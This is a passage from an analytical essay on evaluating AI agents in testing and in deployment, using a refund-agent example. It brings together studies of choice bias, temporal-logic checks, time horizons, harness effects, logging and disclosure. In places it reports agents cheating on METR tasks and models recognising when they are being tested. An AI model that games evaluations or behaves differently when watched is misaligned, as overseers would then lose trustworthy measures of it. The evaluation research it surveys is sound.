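Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to shopping agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their software edited the pages of a simulated online shop before the agent received them. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart within ten actions. Either product would have completed the task, so measuring completion alone would not have shown how the agents chose.

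The main experiment used 50 pairs of products and ten short nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!". Each nudge appeared on the first product, the second or neither, giving 1,500 trials. Cherep and colleagues then repeated the trials with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with equal ratings and equal prices. In all, they ran over 80,000 trials on 17 models. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the original pairs.

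The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product.

| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, with ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
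| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Among the people, only nudges had a statistically significant effect. A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models between 34 and 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product. GPT-4.1 Nano's choices depended little on anything except which product came first. When the ratings were equal, the models often chose by price instead, and Llama 4 Maverick became 93 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product. The effect disappeared when the prices were also equal, which suggests that the models were responding to the price itself and not to something that tends to go with it.

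The six models in this part of the study nearly ignored expert recommendations when the instructions said that the user didn't trust experts, and almost always followed them when the instructions said that she valued such recommendations highly.

Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased, which seems too harsh for some of these results. If a user hasn't said what she wants, choosing the higher-rated or cheaper product is a sensible guess, and a nudge that mentions free shipping describes a real advantage. The effect of order is harder to justify, because appearing in the first tab doesn't make a product better. The study tested only choices between two products in one text-based shop, with models that are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

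An evaluator could probably have found many of these preferences with single queries, so the experiment does little to support defining agents by action over time. But the preferences could matter a good deal to sellers. In separate shopping experiments, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025).

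### Checking the order of actions

An agent can go wrong by doing things in the wrong order. Once a customer has given a new card number, the refund agent shouldn't pay again until it has checked the first payment. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) points out that evaluators usually score an agent's final answer or have a language model judge it, and that neither method captures how the agent produced the answer.

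Engineers can write such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences:

G(new card → (¬pay U check))

Here G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula means that whenever a customer gives a new card, the agent makes no payment until it checks the first one, and that it eventually checks. A program can test this against a log of tool calls without interpreting anything the agent wrote.

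According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents must do. Its standard forms assume that a system either satisfies a rule or doesn't, but an agent may follow a rule in one run and break it in the next. Probabilistic versions allow for this variation. For example, the formula P≥0.99[φ] requires the rule φ to hold with a probability of at least 99%.

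*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies rules of this kind to a demonstration system from Google. A main agent answers questions about the weather and passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. Under one rule, after control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must say hello and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet running all three agents, ten out of ten runs followed the rules. When a small Llama 3.2 model ran the greeting and farewell agents, three out of ten runs broke the rules.

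In one of the failed runs, the greeting agent said hello and then tried to transfer control to itself. It told the user it had no live weather data. When the user asked again about New York, the weather agent took over and gave her the weather. A test that checked only the final answer would have passed this run.

Ten runs are too few to show that the larger model is safe. An agent that broke the rule a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of ten clean runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives evidence that strong models also break such rules. In retail and airline customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a conformance rate of 77.4% and GPT-5 had one of 83.7%. The paper's software then made the model choose again whenever it was about to break a rule, which raised both rates to 100%. The 100% is unsurprising because the software blocks the violations it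 counts. More interestingly, the agents' usefulness on the tasks also rose by about three percentage points.

These checks only cover the order of events. If the refund agent looked up the first payment, found that the customer had received it, and paid again anyway, the agent would still satisfy the formula. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that its rules can't catch errors of meaning and that developers have to write the rules by hand.

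### One success or eight in a row

Checking the order of an agent's actions in one run doesn't show whether it will behave the same way next time. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that evaluators should treat variation between runs as information rather than noise, because an agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable however good its average performance is.

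Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. Then for k attempts:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all succeed) = pᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is over 99.999%, while its chance of succeeding all eight times is about 17%. The same agent can look nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on which figure its developer reports.

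The right choice depends on how people will use the agent. The first figure suits a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep one that works, while the second suits a shop with eight customers who each get one attempt. For harmful actions, the first formula is more useful, since one occurrence may be enough to do the damage.

Repeated trials can also distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Another agent might always succeed on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. On a randomly chosen task, it has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and the same chance of succeeding all eight times. Real agents seem to fall between the two patterns. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another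 third and had mixed results on the rest.

Developers have begun to publish how often their models succeed on every attempt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test on spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average score could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once.

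An agent can behave consistently and still behave badly. A refund agent could skip the check on the first payment every time, so an evaluator has to apply the order check to all eight runs as well as count how many customers got their money.

### How long a task an agent can complete

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of agents' ability to do long tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

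To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability of success is one half. If H is eight hours and β is 1, the probability is 80% for tasks that take a person two hours, so an agent with an "eight-hour" horizon would still fail a fifth of them.

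METR's idea of a long task has a lot in common with the temporal view. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. Such tasks require connected actions, but the measure records whether the agent succeeded, not how it acted.

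METR still has to consider how an agent acts. Its reviewers check runs for cheating before they calculate the time horizon, and GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how they treated the cheating attempts they found. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

In January, METR (2026) published a note on further limits of the measure. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. None of the tasks involved a multi-turn conversation with a person, so the measure didn't show how an agent would deal with a customer. A shop that can tolerate only one bad refund in 100 would want a 99% horizon, but according to the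 note, measuring that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

The measure has also lagged behind the models. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with these. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September using five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, one of which tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results on 20 November, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

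Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

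Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons measure performance on benchmarks and greatly overstate the length of the tasks an agent can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, and says that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. METR already accepts part of this criticism, saying on its own page that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The horizon is a reasonable way to compare models on software tasks, but a poor way to judge whether the shop can leave its refund agent alone for a day.

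### Whether only results matter

Even if the shop's owner cares only that the right customers get their money, how the agent works can help her predict whether they still will next year. In *Position*, Cherep and colleagues say that dismissing the process because only results matter confuses the moral question of whether the ends justify the means with the practical question of what an evaluator can learn. They argue that an agent's process is often the best guide to its future results when conditions change, when agents interact or when many more people use the system. An agent that refunds everybody will do well while most complaints are honest, but badly once people learn that it never refuses and start making false claims.

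Measuring results can also catch these faults. The owner could send the agent some dishonest customers and count the wrongful refunds, and in the programming example a longer list of dates would have exposed the patching agent. But she can't test every condition, and knowing how the agent acts helps her choose which results to measure. Someone who has watched it pay refunds without asking any questions will immediately think of testing it with dishonest customers.

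Testing how an agent acts can also mislead an evaluator if she relies on her impression of good conduct. The robot that used its noisy sensors coped worse with trouble than the one that ignored them, though most people would expect the opposite.

Another possible reply is to score more things. If an agent shouldn't threaten the other side in a negotiation, the evaluator can also score how it treats them. Cherep and colleagues object that two policies can still match on every item in a longer list. They also point out that evaluators have to discover a problem before they can score it, which seems the better objection. They would keep performance tests, which they consider effective when the metric identifies the property the evaluator cares about.

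### Several right ways to pay a refund

The main difficulty in grading conduct is that a task may have many good solutions. Suppose a refund takes five actions: reading the order, asking about the fault, looking up the rules, paying, and telling the customer. The first three can come in any order, but the payment must follow them and the message must follow the payment, so there are six acceptable sequences. A grader that compared each run with a single reference sequence would fail the other five.

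A rule that only forbids paying too early would accept all six. For this reason, *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* treats a complete map of permitted steps as often over-specified, and checks only some parts of the sequence. But partial rules can also be wrong. For example, a rule requiring the agent to ask about the fault would penalise it for not asking a customer who had described the fault in her first message.

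El Filali and Bedar warn that graders can also depend on assumptions the task never mentioned, such as where the agent should save a file, so the test measures guesswork. Using a language model as the judge avoids the need for rigid rules, but the model has its own biases and might well mark down a good solution because it looks unusual.

This problem may get worse as agents improve, since a more capable agent is more likely to find an unforeseen route. Some of those routes will be clever and others will be cheating, and they can look alike at first. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although in theory the runs themselves need only about a day.

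El Filali and Bedar think the most important part of evaluation is reading the records by hand and sorting the failures into types. Cherep and colleagues think reading a few records is good practice, but that the method is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias. An evaluator could follow both pieces of advice by reading, say, 50 refunds to find out what goes wrong, writing rules to detect it, and running those rules on 1,000 refunds she hasn't read. She should then read some of the refunds that the rules rejected and some that they accepted. If a fifth of the rejected refunds are actually good, she should fix the rules before concluding that the agent is at fault.

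## Evaluating agents in deployment

After the shop's owner has tested the refund agent thoroughly and decided to use it, she still needs to know what her results apply to. They may apply to the language model, which thousands of other companies also use, or only to that model inside the shop's scaffold. They might hold only for the copy she tested if the agent keeps notes, and only for that copy in her shop if her customers or her bank are unusual.

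### What a score belongs to

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, show how much the harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same set of games.

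In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its model to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The table gives the scores, and the costs to the nearest thousand dollars, for four settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

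| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the other, so how much reasoning effort helps Astra depends on the harness.

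TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the press widely compared Astra's score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerated the improvement because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. TNW had also printed the comparison, without mentioning this difference.

But its headline goes too far in the other direction. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported gains for Sol from retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations. Tripling 7.8% would give less than 24%, so the newer model clearly matters too.

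ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The relevant score for the shop is the one from the harness it will run.

The harnesses differ in what one step passes to the next, so the result also supports part of the temporal view. The way steps connect can greatly affect what an agent achieves. But the result doesn't help decide which systems are agents, because Astra acts on feedback in both harnesses.

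Some researchers now test assembled products. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested six models in four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Even a combination may be too broad a unit. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that copies of one system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts. The software that connects an agent to its model also matters. When Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) changed this software for one smart-home agent in *SimVerity*, its scenario-matching share, their measure of how well an auditor can check the agent, rose from between 52% and 88% to 100%.

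### When a changed agent is a different agent

Suppose the shop's provider replaces the model, but the agent keeps its name, notes and unfinished cases. If an agent is a model plus a harness, as Wiedmann and colleagues define it, the shop has a new agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) rejects that shorthand because it doesn't explain what makes two runs at different times runs of the same agent. The paper describes the persistent agent as an identity, a memory and a body of code that can move together to a different model or harness. It distinguishes this migration from a restart, a replication and several other changes, and raises the question of who may authorise the successor. It uses "identity" in a functional sense and doesn't claim that the agent is a person or conscious.

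This account suits questions of responsibility. If the agent promised a customer on Friday that her refund was on its way, the shop should keep that promise on Monday, even if a new model is running by then. But Friday's test results can't be assumed to apply to the new model, which may act differently from the old one after the same history.

If a shop installs ten identical copies of an agent in ten branches, it has ten agents to keep track of, but one evaluation covers them all at first. Their results may diverge once the copies have written different notes. An evaluator should therefore ask whether an agent still responds to each history in the same way and still encounters the same histories, not only whether it is still the same agent.

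*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides memory updates into those that change an external store, such as a database, and those that edit the model's parameters. Correcting a stored note about one bank doesn't change the model, but editing the parameters might alter its responses to customers who have nothing to do with that bank.

Changes to an agent can also be hard to undo. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) gave an agent a description of itself that called for careful reasoning. The experimenter then edited the description and let the agent accumulate memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Restoring the original description without deleting those memories did not bring back the original behaviour. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, and had another model judge the answers, so it shows only that this can happen. Still, a shop that wants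 to return to the version it tested should restore the agent's memories as well as its description.

After such changes, evaluators can use the tests in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which check whether an agent can recall an explicit set of commitments, act on them, protect them, and update or restore them when someone with authority asks. An agent that correctly states its £40 limit and then pays £60 passes only the recall test.

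Retesting an updated agent takes work because rare faults are easy to miss. If the agent paid the wrong person in 1% of refunds, ten independent tests would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and even 300 would have a 5% chance. Few companies seem able to test much more reliably. Of the 27 that AlphaEval surveyed, 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and 70% relied on developers who tested as a side task.

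Sub-agents make evaluation harder still, because the agent itself decides when to create them. The refund agent might start a second agent to chase a courier and give it only a two-line instruction. Even if the sub-agent runs on the same model, it could behave differently because it has never seen the shop's rules. Chan and colleagues warn that each sub-agent is another possible point of failure, and that stopping an agent may also require stopping the ones it has created. They add that there were no methods for detecting when an agent had created one. An evaluator should probably treat sub-agents as part of the system under test and include their steps in the trajectory. Otherwise, a refund agent could pass an order check because a sub-agent, rather than the agent itself, made the forbidden payment.

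### Tracing a pattern to its source

Once an evaluator finds a fault in a deployed agent, the team responsible for it has to decide what to change. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called layer attribution for finding the source of a pattern of behaviour before intervening.

They divide the possible sources into two layers. The foundational computational layer determines what the agent can do, and includes its architecture, memory, perception and internal representations. The behavioural modulation layer shapes how the agent uses those abilities. It includes the agent's role and objectives, the people and agents it deals with, the limits on its actions, and platform rules and the law.

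The evaluator varies the second kind of condition (prompts, roles, metrics and constraints) and checks whether the pattern changes. If it persists, its source is probably foundational, and if it shifts, the source is probably in the modulation layer. Zhang and colleagues also allow for patterns that arise from an interaction between the layers.

Suppose the refund agent approves 90% of valid claims from customers who write fluent English, but 78% of those from customers who write it as a second language. The evaluator prepares complaints with the same facts in both styles and changes one condition at a time. The table gives two sets of invented results, in percentage points.

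| Condition | Gap in shop A | Gap in shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 12 | 12 |
| Same instructions in other words | 12 | 11 |
| Role changed from "fraud officer" to "customer adviser" | 11 | 3 |
| No target for keeping refunds low | 12 | 4 |

In shop A, the gap hardly changes, which suggests the problem is in the foundational layer. The model may be worse at understanding these customers, and the shop might need a different one. In shop B, the gap nearly disappears when the model is given a new role or the target is removed. The model can evidently understand the complaints, but its instructions make it treat unusual wording as a sign of fraud. The shop can fix this by rewriting the instructions.

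Zhang and colleagues worry about repairs that improve only the output. Shop A could force the agent to approve the same share of claims from both groups. The approval rates would then look fair, but the agent would still misread some complaints and refund the wrong people.

This rule is a sensible way to begin an investigation, and much better than adding another sentence to the prompt and hoping it works. But it can mislead an evaluator who treats it as more than a first guess.

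### Where the rule goes wrong

Evaluators can only show that a pattern persists across the conditions they have varied. If the evaluator in shop A had also let the agent ask each customer one more question, the gap might have vanished, and her results would then have pointed to the other layer. She can't try every role and instruction, so "foundational" often means that she hasn't yet found anything that changes the pattern.

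She may also miss a real shift, or see one that isn't there, because her test is too small. With 100 separate complaints from each group, the standard error of a 12-point gap is about five points, so a fall from 12 points to five could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 from each group, a fall of that size would be clear.

Preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a harder problem for the framework. Developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. Zhang and colleagues place this training mainly in the modulation layer, because it shapes which behaviours the model expresses. But it changes the model's weights, and the shop can't undo it with a prompt. If human raters had preferred polished writing, the agent might favour customers who write well, whatever role the evaluator gives it. An evaluator following the rule would then attribute the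 gap to the foundational layer, although the framework places its cause mainly in the modulation layer.

A defender of the rule could reply that it requires varying objectives, including the training objective. If the developers retrained the model with different raters, the gap would shift and the rule would give the right answer. This defence works for the developers, but the shop can't retrain the model. An easier test would be to compare the model before and after preference training, if the developers were willing to share both versions.

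Memory is similarly hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues list memory, including the text in the context window, as a foundational component, but they also list "memory states" and memory scaffolds among the things that modulate behaviour. Suppose the refund agent once wrote in its file that badly written complaints are usually false. The gap would persist through every change of role or wording as long as the scaffold kept loading the note, so it would look foundational, yet anyone with access to the file could remove the gap in a few seconds by deleting the note. *Layered Mutability* reports a similar case, in which the behaviour persisted after the description was restored while the memories remained.

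The rule can also hide an interaction between the model and its instructions. Suppose the model often misunderstands complaints from second-language speakers, but this does harm only because the shop tells it to refuse any claim it finds unclear. Removing that instruction closes the gap, so the rule attributes the gap to the modulation layer. But the model still misunderstands the complaints, and the gap will return the next time the shop needs a quick decision.

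An evaluator would get a clearer picture by asking where someone could intervene to change the agent's behaviour. The evaluator could distinguish between what the model learned in its initial training on text, what later training changed, and what its notes, instructions and tools supply during use. The shop using the agent controls most of the third group, and the developer controls most of the other two.

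The paper is a perspective and reports no experiment. It describes making layer attribution operational as the next task. A researcher could test the attribution rule by giving some agents a bias through further training, some through instructions and some through a note in memory, then having evaluators who don't know which is which apply the rule. Until someone does this, nobody knows how often the rule identifies the right source.

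### What agents do in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best field measurements. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through Anthropic's public interface, as well as data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, including 500,000 interactive sessions.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it harder work.

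People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every action. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

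Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. This supports the relational part of the temporal and relational view. A laboratory test can't measure what changes over 750 sessions if it leaves out the user or uses one who never learns.

In the other sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so the refund agent's closing message would count.

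These figures call for some caution. Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying records. Where they could check, Claude sometimes saw human involvement that wasn't there, so the real share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. Some of the riskiest actions seem to have come from security tests. About half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to notice.

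Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests from customers' agents into sessions, so it had to analyse each of the million calls in isolation. It could not tell, for example, whether an agent making a payment had already made the same payment an hour earlier. The sample covers thousands of customers but leaves out the connections over time that make these systems agents on the temporal view. The Claude Code data includes those connections, but only for one product. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but these are also Claude Code sessions.

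### What developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They relied on public information and letters to the developers, and ran no tests of their own.

Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. Only four agents had safety documentation about the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found nothing about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents. An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, since it may have kept the results private. The researchers wrote to all the developers, but only four sent substantive comments.

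The gaps exist partly because no single company controls the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses set up their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. If the shop built its refund agent this way, each company could truthfully say it had checked its own part, even though nobody had tested the parts together.

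The two studies also count different things as agents. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it act. The Index requires the ability to make at least three tool calls without help, to change things on a computer and to handle a range of tasks. An agent that only handled refunds would therefore meet Anthropic's definition but not the Index's. Because of this difference, one can't apply the Index's disclosure figures to the agents behind Anthropic's million tool calls.

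### Tests compared with later conduct

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that test results don't reliably predict how AI systems behave in real use. It cites a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Such findings show a gap between test results and real use, but they don't show how large it will be for a given agent.

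Williams and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They replayed old conversations to forecast how models would behave after release, then compared the forecasts with what the released models did. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance.

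One reason may be that models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label records of its own behaviour according to whether they came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only about 5% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Recognising a test sometimes leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, but evaluators can't safely rely on that.

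They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one release than between successive models. OpenAI had changed the standing instructions and other settings while each model was in use, and people's requests may have changed too. An unchanged model name was therefore weak evidence that earlier measurements still held.

Their main data come from chat and leave out business customers and programming agents. For customer service, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries on τ-Bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score wouldn't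 correct the error. They were also more polite than real people and asked more questions, so they may be a poor test of an agent whose customers are mostly curt and angry.

Real equipment can also produce unexpected results. When Zhan and colleagues replayed simulated scenarios in physical smart homes and checked the results independently, they found that task completion, the system's report and the actual outcome could all differ within a single run. The refund agent has the same problem when the payment system accepts a transfer that the bank later returns.

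Failures of this kind were partly predictable. Zhan and colleagues built a risk profile from earlier trials and froze it before the evaluation. The profile predicted failures better than a simpler method in all 11 remaining sessions. They use such predictions to decide whether to clear an agent for deployment, withhold judgement or investigate further.

### Logs and identifiers

Evaluating the refund agent over months requires records that connect its actions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives examples of problems such records can reveal, including an agent that scored badly because the test cut it off too early and one that scored well while ignoring a requirement to get the user's confirmation. The table lists what an evaluator of the refund agent would need.

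| What she wants to know | What the record must contain | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent acted as it did | The exact input to the model at each step | Whoever runs the scaffold |
| Whether the agent has changed | Versions of the model, instructions and tools, and dated copies of its notes | The model's provider and the shop |
| Which actions belong together | An identifier for each task, and for the agent that created each sub-agent | The shop, if the scaffold assigns them |
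| What happened in the end | Bank records and the customer's later messages | The bank and the shop |

No single party has all of this. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's operator can generally see everything it does, while a tool's provider sees only the requests that reach it. The bank would see two payments of £40 but not the conversation between them. When agents interact, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, an evaluator also needs to match the messages in one agent's log with those in another's.

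Current products fall well short of this. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provide detailed records of their actions, while 12 offer either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Six agents present themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so websites can check where they came from. A signature would let the shop's bank confirm which company's agent sent a request, but not whether the customer was entitled to the money.

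Better records also create privacy risks. A full log of refunds would contain customers' names, bank details and complaints, some of them embarrassing. Even an identifier with no name attached can reveal a good deal, because it links one person's messages, and forty messages reveal more together than separately. Anthropic protects privacy by reporting only groups of actions from enough different customers, but this excludes unusual uses, including some that an evaluator might most want to see.

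Access is just as difficult. Williams and colleagues got their best forecasts from private conversations that only OpenAI holds. When they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders can therefore do useful work with public data, at least for chat, but the company they are studying will usually know more than they do. Chan and colleagues discuss the risk that making agents more visible could concentrate power. If every agent had to run through a few large companies that kept the logs, those companies would learn a great deal about everyone else's business.

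The shop could reduce these risks by keeping the full record itself for a few months and identifying each task to the model's provider only by a random number. The provider could then link the steps of a refund without learning more about the customer than the messages already contain. An outside evaluator could run her checks on the shop's own computers and take away only the totals. She would also need permission to read some of the complaints, since she couldn't tell from the totals whether her checks were wrong.
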